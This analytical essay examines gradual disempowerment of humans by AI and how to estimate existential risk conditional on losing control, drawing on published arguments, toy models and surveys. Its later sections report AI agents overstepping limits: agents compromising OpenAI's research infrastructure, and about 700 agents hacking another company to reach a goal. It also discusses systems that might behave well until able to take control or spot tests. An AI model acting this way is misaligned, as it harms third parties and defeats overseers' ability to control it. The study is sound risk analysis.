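If δ is 0, humans live as they did before AI. If it is 0.5, they get half their earlier payoff, and if it is 1, they get nothing. The model does not predict δ. In his illustrative path, Mohseni sets δ to rise from 0.2 to 0.95. He says he assumes, and has not shown, that humans lose more from conflict as AI becomes more capable.

The model therefore shows that powerless humans cannot count on trade to protect them, but not that they face a high existential risk. A group can fall well below its baseline without coming near extinction. Average world income is several times what it was in 1900, and humanity wasn't about to die out then. On definitions that depend on humanity's potential, an existential catastrophe might still include permanent poverty, or even living comfortably forever on 1% of what humans could have had.

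The same low average payoff can also result from very different outcomes for individuals. If δ is 0.95, everyone might be alive and very poor, or 95% of people might be dead while the others live as before. Anyone estimating existential risk would want to know which outcome is more likely and whether the survivors could recover.

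## How AI systems could come to dominate gradually

Mohseni's model describes what humans could expect once AI systems no longer needed them, but barely covers how that would come about. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one route in the conference paper "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human work and judgement. It does not require anyone to seize power. David Duvenaud, a co-author, says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could happen even if every AI system faithfully did what its owners wanted.

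The argument makes roughly six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work and consent.
2. AI systems will become able to do this work, and competition will push firms and governments to use them.
3. Firms and governments will then have less reason to look after people, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so.
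4. Losing influence in one area will make it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. At some point the loss may become irreversible.
6. Such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Bales doubted that AI systems would have boundless goals, but this argument does not require any of them to have such a goal.

### Work, taxes and culture

Most adults can sell their labour, so employers have to pay them and shops have to stock what they want. Duvenaud accepts in principle that comparative advantage would always leave people some paid work, but thinks that hiring them may be more trouble than it is worth, just as few employers would want a twelve-year-old, even at a dollar an hour. If AI systems became much better surgeons than humans, a hospital that let a human operate would look reckless, even in a society where everyone loved humans and wanted them to have work.

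People who owned AI systems could live on the profits instead. Duvenaud thinks this protection is more fragile than it looks, citing the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Barnett used the same aristocrats as a reassuring example because many of them went on living well, which is compatible with Duvenaud's point. But the aristocrats also had a house of Parliament that could veto laws until 1911, and humans might have nothing like it. Duvenaud adds that someone who loses all their savings today can start again by working, which they could not do if human labour were worth almost nothing.

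The argument about the state depends on Duvenaud's claim that Western governments have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. His own example of North Korea shows that being needed is not enough, since its government treats its people terribly even though it depends on them to farm and to fill a huge army.

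States that live off oil are a better test, because they can raise money without much help from most of their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This evidence gives some support to the claim that governments neglect people they do not need, but it also suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

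Rulers depend on soldiers as well as taxpayers. Someone who declares himself president on the radio today has to persuade the army, and anyone who doubts him can ring a soldier they know. If robots did the fighting, whoever controlled them would not have to persuade anybody. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by something much faster, such as a coup. The slow loss would then matter mainly because it left people unable to prevent what followed.

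The claim about culture is the hardest to test. Customs and ideas spread from person to person, and in the past a group whose customs were harmful enough tended to shrink or to adopt better ones. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in neither violence nor sex. A crusade also killed many of them, so celibacy was not the only cause of their decline. Among AI systems, ideas could spread without helping any human to survive.

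This could begin before AI systems produce culture on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a newspaper's reporters use an assistant that makes them much faster but shifts their articles towards views they wouldn't otherwise hold. If the newspaper drives its slower rivals out of business, the news will reflect human values less, even though every article still has a human byline.

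The areas also affect one another. If firms replaced most office workers, the government would collect less income tax and might come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue. Those companies could then bargain for laws that suited them, while their systems wrote much of what voters read. People would have less money to spend on political campaigns and less political influence to protect their wages.

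But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and they have more time for politics. Duvenaud expects that if a state payment were people's only income, many would become full-time activists for a larger one. He thinks politics would then become so unstable that governments would want to weaken their citizens' power. A government that voters could still remove would find this difficult, so his account is most plausible where voters have already lost that ability.

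The loss might become irreversible because people forget how to do what they have delegated. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which humans delegate more because they are slower than AI systems. Their own abilities then decline, which makes it harder for them to resist further delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. For example, a parliament could keep voting on budgets that none of its members could understand, check or replace.

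*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that the argument assumes too much about the present. People can lose the ability to correct institutions only if those institutions now respond to them well enough for correction to work. Duvenaud says that human control over states is already very weak in many ways. If people have less control now, AI can take less of it away, and less of a future disaster can be blamed on AI. This does not refute the argument, since even weak control can be worth keeping, but the size of the loss is hard to estimate without first measuring how much influence people have now.

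### From lost influence to catastrophe

If only extinction or ruin counts as an existential catastrophe, the argument's last claim needs evidence that people without influence would also lose the means to live.

Chin and colleagues note that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people's share of power and wealth falls, though they may still be richer than their grandparents. It is absolute when they also become unable to meet their own needs. The historical part of the argument mostly supports the relative kind. It explains why firms and governments might stop having a reason to keep people well, but not why they would have a reason to harm them.

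Duvenaud gives such a reason with a comparison to monkeys living in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest. Without one, each new household at the edge of the city gains by clearing a little more, and the forest can vanish without anyone deciding to destroy it. This resembles the loss of orangutan habitat on Borneo, and it would become more likely once land or energy was scarce. Mohseni's bargaining results support the same worry, since people with no leverage could not demand that the clearing stop.

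Still, this is much weaker support than the argument's earlier claims have. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small income forever. He expects that AI systems or governments would one day find it wasteful to keep humans alive, but that depends on what they would value, which the argument from economic need does not establish.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post about the paper, expects AI to concentrate power in the hands of some humans, or of AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary way, and finds this more plausible than all humans losing power together. If some humans held the power, humanity as a whole would not be powerless, although nearly everyone in it might be, as in Mohseni's example of an elite.

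### Superior software and corporations

The research group AI Impacts catalogues a shorter argument, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), which relies on AI being better than humans rather than on institutions needing humans less. In this argument, AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems also take some decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good at manipulating situations. Humans therefore lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human values. The last step is again an inference from human powerlessness to a bad outcome, without further support.

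The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people don't generally seem to lose power by having software far superior to them. A driver with a navigation system lets it choose every turn and usually gets where she wanted to go. An airline's software sets thousands of prices a day, yet the airline does not lose control of its business.

The driver can tell whether she has arrived, though, and can switch the system off if it takes her to the wrong town. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's example of an owner without these advantages, an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some of the many applicants are dishonest, and the child can't tell which ones would act in his interest, because the dishonest ones interview just as well. Owning better software is safe as long as the owner can judge the results and replace the software.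 The counterargument shows that superior ability alone does not take control away from anyone, but it leaves open whether people could supervise a system whose work they couldn't assess.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubts that greater intelligence brings power as reliably as the argument assumes. Elephants are smarter than gnats, she points out, but do not rule them. Americans with an IQ of 130 tend to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ. Money, allies and a good reputation also bring power, and AI systems may start with none of them. These are reasons to doubt that AI systems would win an open contest with humans. They matter less if employers and officials hand work over to AI systems, because the systems would then gain power without a contest.

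She also tests the standard argument for AI risk by replacing AI systems with corporations. A corporation pursues goals such as revenue, which do not match human values, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the right goals. It is far more capable than any individual, and it tends to accumulate money and influence. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people think they will destroy humanity.

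Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI should then include these differences, because it cannot be sound for AI systems if the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for corporations.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that corporations have stayed fairly safe because they need employees who can quit, strike or talk to journalists, and customers who can buy from someone else. Replacing the employees with an AI system would remove part of this restraint. Grace's objection is therefore much stronger against arguments that rely on goals and intelligence alone than against this one.

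Human employees have not always been enough to restrain a corporation. The East India Company controlled taxation in Bengal during the 1770 famine, which killed millions of people, and it kept collecting taxes. Its employees answered to shareholders in London, and starving Bengalis had little influence over either group. Employees seem to protect the people they live among better than strangers, so replacing employees with AI might make less difference to groups that corporations already mistreat.

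### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, discussing Kulveit and colleagues together with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many smaller harms accumulate as AI systems manipulate people, make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, spread surveillance, destabilise the economy and infringe rights. Each harm makes society less able to cope with the others, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they keep running but stop serving people.

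Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. People notice changes, explain them to one another, organise and fight. Industrialisation produced Marxism, labour movements and their opponents, and these changed the society that Marx had described. Predicting an AI takeover could even mobilise people to prevent it. His term "social singularity" refers to the moment when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, which might come long before the technology reaches the level people fear.

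He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over its economy and public debate, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and in different ways, which is a good reason to expect several outcomes. But Duvenaud thinks a country that kept people in charge at some cost to its economy would be at a disadvantage in competing with countries that did not.

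Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. They lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers did better in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé considered these riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. But many farmers could easily give up threshing machines, which had saved them little money because labour was cheap. A country would find it much harder to give up AI systems that did most of its work.

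Strikes have a similar limit, since they can slow people's replacement by AI only while those people are hard to replace. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for almost five months and won rules on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance may therefore work well early on and badly later.

A toy model shows how much this timing matters. Let *H* be human influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the spread of AI takes away a fixed amount *L* each year, and that people win back *r* × *H* × (1 − *H*). They protest more as they lose more, hence the factor 1 − *H*, but they achieve less when they have little influence left, hence the factor *H*. The yearly change is then

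*r* × *H* × (1 − *H*) − *L*.

If *r* is 0.4, people can win back at most 0.1 a year, which happens when their influence, *H*, is 0.5. Suppose AI takes away 0.075 a year. Influence falls from 1 to 0.75 and stays there, because people then win back as much as AI takes away. If a crisis reduced it to 0.5, it would recover. But below a tipping point of 0.25, people would win back less than they lost, and their influence would run down to nothing. At 0.2, for example, they would win back only 0.064 a year. If AI took away more than 0.1 a year, no level of influence would be stable.

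Jedlička is right that leaving out the term for resistance makes disempowerment look inevitable, because influence then always falls to zero. Including the term makes disempowerment avoidable, but whether people avoid it depends on numbers that nobody has measured. His critique therefore succeeds against the claim that society will slide smoothly into powerlessness, but it does not show that the danger is small.

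Jedlička himself warns that past societies' success in correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias, that governments may suppress unrest and become stronger as a result, and that some futures may still end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He somewhat overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They do consider revolution, but expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it. Jedlička gives reasons to expect people to revolt, but few to expect them to win against such forces.

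### Is a slow transition safer?

People who expect AI to take over quickly often assume that a slower transition would be safer. In support of this, Grace argues that if AI systems at first do only a tiny part of the world's thinking, any that try to grab power will be too weak to succeed, and humans will have decades of experience with such attempts before AI systems do most of the thinking. She also expects some employers to avoid AI systems because nobody can verify what they want, which would slow their spread where trust matters most.

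A slow transition would also give people time to fit AI systems into existing law. Guive thought AI systems would be more likely to respect human property if they joined human organisations gradually. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and a human owns. Anyone its agents harmed could sue the company, even if they couldn't tell which of many copies was responsible.

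*How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems control more of the economy. It replies that the returns from automating human labour must go somewhere anyway. This is a fair defence of giving A-corps human owners, since the profits at least start out in human hands. But an owner who cannot follow what her company does may end up with little real control over it, like the parliament that votes on budgets it cannot understand.

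People might not notice a slow loss of influence, which can make it more dangerous than a faster one. In the toy model, people notice and respond to everything they lose, and when AI takes away 0.075 a year, their influence settles at 0.75. If they noticed only half of what they lost, they would win back half as much, at most 0.05 a year, and their influence would fall to zero even if AI took away only 0.06 a year.

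Duvenaud considers good advice from AI systems the best reason for hope here. A loyal AI system that was good at forecasting could warn its user that a law would weaken her rights in twenty years. But people often see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. Governments and companies may also give the public weaker versions of AI that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

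He describes the problem as a race to reach enforceable international agreements before humans lose the power to shape them. Humans now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating across countries. AI may make coordination much easier, for example by letting rival states build a system that all of them can inspect and that enforces their agreements, but it may also reduce human influence in the meantime. A slower transition helps only if it delays the loss of influence more than it delays the tools for coordination.

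Some of the people best placed to notice the change have little reason to look for it. Kulveit argues in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, that leading AI companies gain nothing if their researchers take the argument for gradual disempowerment seriously. The companies' founders worried about the power and technical risks of AI and planned to influence how developers build it, but those plans may give them little influence over the wider economy. Chin and colleagues report that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, so that people can see it falling before the loss becomes hard to reverse.

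### How far delegation has gone

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs, because they use their own systems heavily and publish some of the results. In September 2026, Anthropic rated its AI model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may be biased in favor of work by similar models.

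Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes three possible futures. AI progress may stall, it may make people much more productive while they keep control of its direction, or AI systems may eventually build their successors without human help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company believes it is in the second future, where 100 people might do the work of 10,000. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

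OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they accomplish. If a workday is eight hours, agents run for about 25 hours for each day a person works. A researcher can easily reach this figure by leaving four agents running while she attends meetings.

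OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a system. Some of its data fit this description. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But agents have become so good at fixing technical problems that some teams see fewer colleagues at their help sessions, and one has stopped holding them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could also lead an organisation to slowly lose the habit of solving its problems without AI.

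People can delegate work and still keep control of it. Someone who hires a builder keeps control of her house if she can say what she wants, check the work, and dismiss the builder without losing the house. By the same test, OpenAI still had considerable control in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and later restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company had temporarily lost control of some of its agents, but it could still stop the work and set new conditions for resuming it.

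This control has a limit. On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, a new model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. People could restrict a particular model quite easily, but this hardly reduced the total amount of AI training. Stopping all of it would be much harder, especially with competition.

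Outside AI companies, people do not always delegate more over time. Anthropic's economic research team sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with Claude. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service were augmentation and 45% were automation. In the previous report, automation had been slightly more common than augmentation. These figures cover only one company's chat service and leave out the software that businesses build on its models, where fewer people may be watching.

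Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. METR doubts that staff surveys can reliably show how much AI speeds up work, and thinks the report overlooks the possibility that research could accelerate a lot before AI systems fully automate it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. If a company began to approve its agents' work without really checking it, its formal rules might stay the same, and outsiders would probably learn of the change only if the company told them.

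## Putting powerlessness into a risk estimate

Figures on how much work AI companies delegate help to estimate how likely humans are to lose control. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen to humans afterwards, so a risk estimate should keep the two questions apart. Write *L* for "humans lose control within the period" and *C* for "humanity suffers an existential catastrophe within the period". Then

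P(*C*) = P(*L*) × P(*C* | *L*) + P(not *L*) × P(*C* | not *L*).

The inference from powerlessness concerns the conditional risk, P(*C* | *L*). The term after the plus sign covers catastrophes that happen while humans are still in charge, such as a nuclear war. Any estimate of the total risk should include that term, but the example below leaves it out.

### An illustrative estimate

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose that humans have a 50% chance of losing control over the next century, and that only extinction or ruin counts as a catastrophe. What happens after the loss depends on whether anything still protects humans, such as AI systems that care about them, laws that AI systems need for their own sake, or some remaining leverage. Suppose that protections persist in 60% of the cases in which humans lose control, and leave a 5% risk of catastrophe. Without them, the risk is 60%.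 The conditional risk is then

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%,

and the total is 50% × 27% = 13.5%.

The cases without protections account for 24 of those 27 percentage points. Halving the risk that remains with protections, to 2.5%, would lower the total only to about 12.8%, while making the protections persist in 80% of cases would lower it to 8%.

The 60% has to be the chance that protections persist *given* that humans have lost control. Courts protect property fairly well today, but they might not survive whatever ended human control, so it helps to ask how control was lost. Suppose two thirds of losses are gradual and leave protections in place 80% of the time, while one third are violent and do so only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the conditional risk is 16% for a gradual loss and 49% for a violent one. The 27% is therefore too high for someone considering only gradual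 disempowerment.

The 60% risk without protections also combines the chance of a disaster with the chance of never recovering from it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the failure to recover as a separate step that needs its own evidence. If unprotected humans have a 75% chance of a civilisation-wide disaster, and an 80% chance of never recovering if one happens, their risk is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. Food stores and scattered settlements could lower the second number even if AI systems treated humans no better.

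If permanent loss of control is itself the catastrophe, and every loss in the example is permanent, the conditional risk is 100% and the total is 50%. One person could say 13.5% and another 50% while expecting the same events. They would still disagree about what to do, because on the wider definition only keeping control lowers the risk, and better protections for people who have lost it don't.

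A lower conditional risk doesn't always mean a safer world. In the example, humans lose control in 50 of 100 possible futures, 30 with protections and 20 without. Suppose better monitoring keeps humans in charge in 25 of the 30 protected futures but only 5 of the 20 unprotected ones, because the most dangerous systems are the hardest to catch. The total risk falls from 13.5% to about 9%, but the conditional risk rises from 27% to 46%, because 15 of the 20 remaining losses of control happen without protections.

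### How the risk adds up over time

If a powerless group faces the same risk *h* every year, its risk over *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Yearly risk | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Barnett and Grilo could both accept a yearly risk of 0.1% and still seem to disagree. Grilo, thinking about the next fifty years, would put the total risk at about 5%. Barnett, who was worried only about the long term, could consider the next five thousand years and conclude that a catastrophe is almost certain.

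They might also disagree about the rate itself, and near-term events would hardly help settle that. A group facing a 0.1% risk each year has about a 95% chance of surviving fifty years, and a group facing 0.01% has a 99.5% chance. Even an outside observer who watched a group survive for fifty years should raise the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by only about 5%.

The risk need not stay constant. If a yearly risk of 0.1% halved every fifty years, the total risk would never exceed about 7%, however long the group lasted. So the long-term disagreement depends heavily on whether powerless humans would eventually reach a stable arrangement or keep facing new dangers.

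In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years and expect new dangers to keep appearing. Some advances would make AI systems more dangerous before safety methods caught up, and developers would probably use any gains in safety to build more powerful systems. If each such episode carried a 2% risk of destroying humanity, the cumulative risk after fifty episodes would be about 64%, even if the years between them were perfectly safe. This argument is mainly about humans who still supervise AI systems. After a loss of control, AI systems would decide how fast to develop, and they might have their own reasons to be more or less careful.

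### Where Carlsmith's doubts lie

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his first five claims to get a 5.4% chance that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all humans by 2070 without anyone intending it. He gives 95% to his sixth claim, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which brings the total risk to about 5%. Only the 95% is a conditional risk in the sense used here. Almost all of his doubt is therefore about whether humans will lose control.

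He thinks people may keep control even after things start to go wrong. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but that is very far from disempowering humanity. Serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large drop in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But he thinks competition could push developers to deploy unsafe systems anyway, and that systems with long-term goals might behave well until they could take control.

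Carlsmith warns readers not to rely much on the exact figure. When he tries low and high probabilities for the claims, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Multiplying many probabilities can also bias the result. People may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier claims were true, and anyone reluctant to give very high probabilities will get a lower result as steps are added. He therefore also tries a version with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, though he admits he already knew the answer he was trying to match.

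The product is also a lower bound on the risk Carlsmith has in mind, because AI systems could seize power even if some of his claims were false. He would add a percentage point or two for this. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, as well as a gradual loss of influence to AI systems that do what their owners want. Including gradual loss would require a separate estimate with its own conditional risk. Carlsmith's 95% would be too high for that conditional risk unless losing influence is itself the catastrophe.

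### A forum model that starts from catastrophes

In 2023, forum users built a scenario model that seems at first to estimate the conditional risk directly. It puts the probability of "existential catastrophe given loss of control" at 5.7%, assuming that people develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match humans at most tasks) by 2070.

The model starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The model divides this by a 65% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, which gives 26%. It then assumes that 35% of such catastrophes would involve a loss of control, and that humanity would never recover from about 63% of those. Multiplying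 the 26% by these two fractions gives 5.7%.

But this is the probability that humans lose control *and* suffer an existential catastrophe. The conditional risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe if humans lose control, is that figure divided by the probability that they lose control at all, which the model does not estimate. The model starts from catastrophes, so it leaves out futures in which humans lose control and nobody dies. The conditional risk would be 63% if humans lost control only in the model's catastrophic scenarios, which have a combined probability of about 9%, but 11% if they had a 50% chance of losing control.

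The model's more useful estimate is the additional 6% probability it assigns to existential catastrophes in which humans keep control of AI, such as nuclear wars or engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. If that is roughly right, keeping control of AI would remove only about half of the existential risk from AI.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive. A scientific barrier may stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If such systems appear, their goals may give them no reason to destroy humanity. If their goals are dangerous, people may be able to detect and disable them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail.

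Each percentage below is the chance that a protection works if the ones above it have failed. The people in the columns are imaginary.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Trusts alignment | Trusts a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barrier | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
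| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, although their estimates of the chance that each protection will fail differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident, because every protection has its own problems. For example, a ban would have to last for thousands of years while each country and company had something to gain by breaking it. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even someone who thinks a barrier or a ban has an 80% chance of working can put the risk below 5% only if they think there is more than a 75% chance that harmless goals or oversight will work.

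Their total covers a narrower set of outcomes than permanent disempowerment. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems rule but may leave people largely free in their personal lives. People would survive this outcome, even if they never regained any influence.

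The table doesn't give the risk of destruction if humans lose control, because its harmless goals include those of AI systems that take over the world government and let humans flourish, as well as those of systems that never take over. The moderate optimist expects AI systems to become extremely powerful but have harmless goals in 12.5% of futures, and expects destruction in 6.25%. Suppose all of the destruction comes through a loss of control. If humans also lose control in every future with harmless goals, the conditional risk is 6.25/18.75, or 33%. If they keep control in all of those futures, it is 100%. Both results fit every number in the column, so a person could accept the 6.25% while thinking that humans who lose control will usually be fine.

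### What the surveys ask

The best-known survey of AI researchers also combines extinction and severe disempowerment, which a conditional estimate has to separate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the fourth came out in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. That round still asks about the two outcomes together, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

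*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording of a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to this question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the new round, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the new round, about half of the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

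Two researchers who both answer 10% may mean different things. One may see a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The other may see a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people live on without influence. Because of the word "similarly", each researcher also has to decide what kind of disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Someone with Barnett's views might be almost certain that humans will lose most of their influence and still give a low answer, because they don't think a peaceful loss is nearly that bad.

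The 2023 round gives a small hint that the combination matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. IFLScience quotes its finding that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of more than 10%. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. Some researchers may have been counting kinds of disempowerment that they did not consider extremely bad, but the gap is small and changes in wording often change people's answers. The central answer was 5% whether the question covered only the next 100 years or had no time limit, so respondents either expected nearly all of the risk to come early or paid little attention to the period.

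About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents people at leading AI companies, who publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The choice of respondents can change the result a great deal. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a very similar question before the event, probably in large part because people who were already worried chose to come.

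AI researchers know a lot about whether AI systems are likely to become powerful and hard to control. But whether humans would then be safe depends partly on what makes laws last, how rulers treat people they do not need, and who owns the land. Experience with machine learning would not obviously help much in judging these.

### Comparing unlike numbers

Other published estimates cover only extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at around 3%. Some recent personal estimates are much higher. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, shared Coxon's concern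 and gave an estimate. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe after AI systems seize power | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 round | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | 10% (median) |
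| Forecasting tournament | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's 10% is much more alarming than the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, because it excludes disempowerment and covers only ten years. Spread evenly over those years, it would be just over 1% a year, compared with about 0.04% a year for the tournament. Irving's 50% has no time period, so it cannot be converted to an annual rate. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so it is not his overall estimate of the risk.

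Of the estimates in the table, only Carlsmith's includes a separate probability for losing control. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This does not count as another extinction estimate, because a person can think that losing control would be catastrophic without expecting everyone to die.

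### What should change the conditional risk

An observation, however impressive, should change the conditional risk only if its likelihood depends on whether protections will persist or fail. In the illustrative example, protections have a 60% chance of persisting. Evidence that is three times as likely if they will persist raises that chance to about 82% and lowers the conditional risk from 27% to 15%. Evidence that is three times as likely if they will fail raises the conditional risk to about 42%.

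Good behaviour by today's AI systems is mostly weak evidence that they care about humans, because an indifferent system would also treat humans well if it still needed them or expected them to shut it down. Stronger evidence would come from how a system treats people who have nothing to offer it when it believes that nobody is watching. Researchers can try to create such situations, but a capable system may recognise the test.

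Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, because an indifferent system that depends on humans has a reason to behave well. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The agents disregarded someone else's property to reach a goal, and that kind of behaviour would endanger powerless humans. The incident should raise the conditional risk somewhat, but less if developers can reliably train such behaviour away, and more if similar incidents continue after they have tried.

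More capable AI systems make it more likely that humans will lose control, but they do not necessarily make that loss more dangerous. The risk conditional on losing control should rise if AI systems learn to run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, because people would then have less leverage. A more impressive system that proves new theorems but still relies on people to keep its computers running matters much less to this risk.

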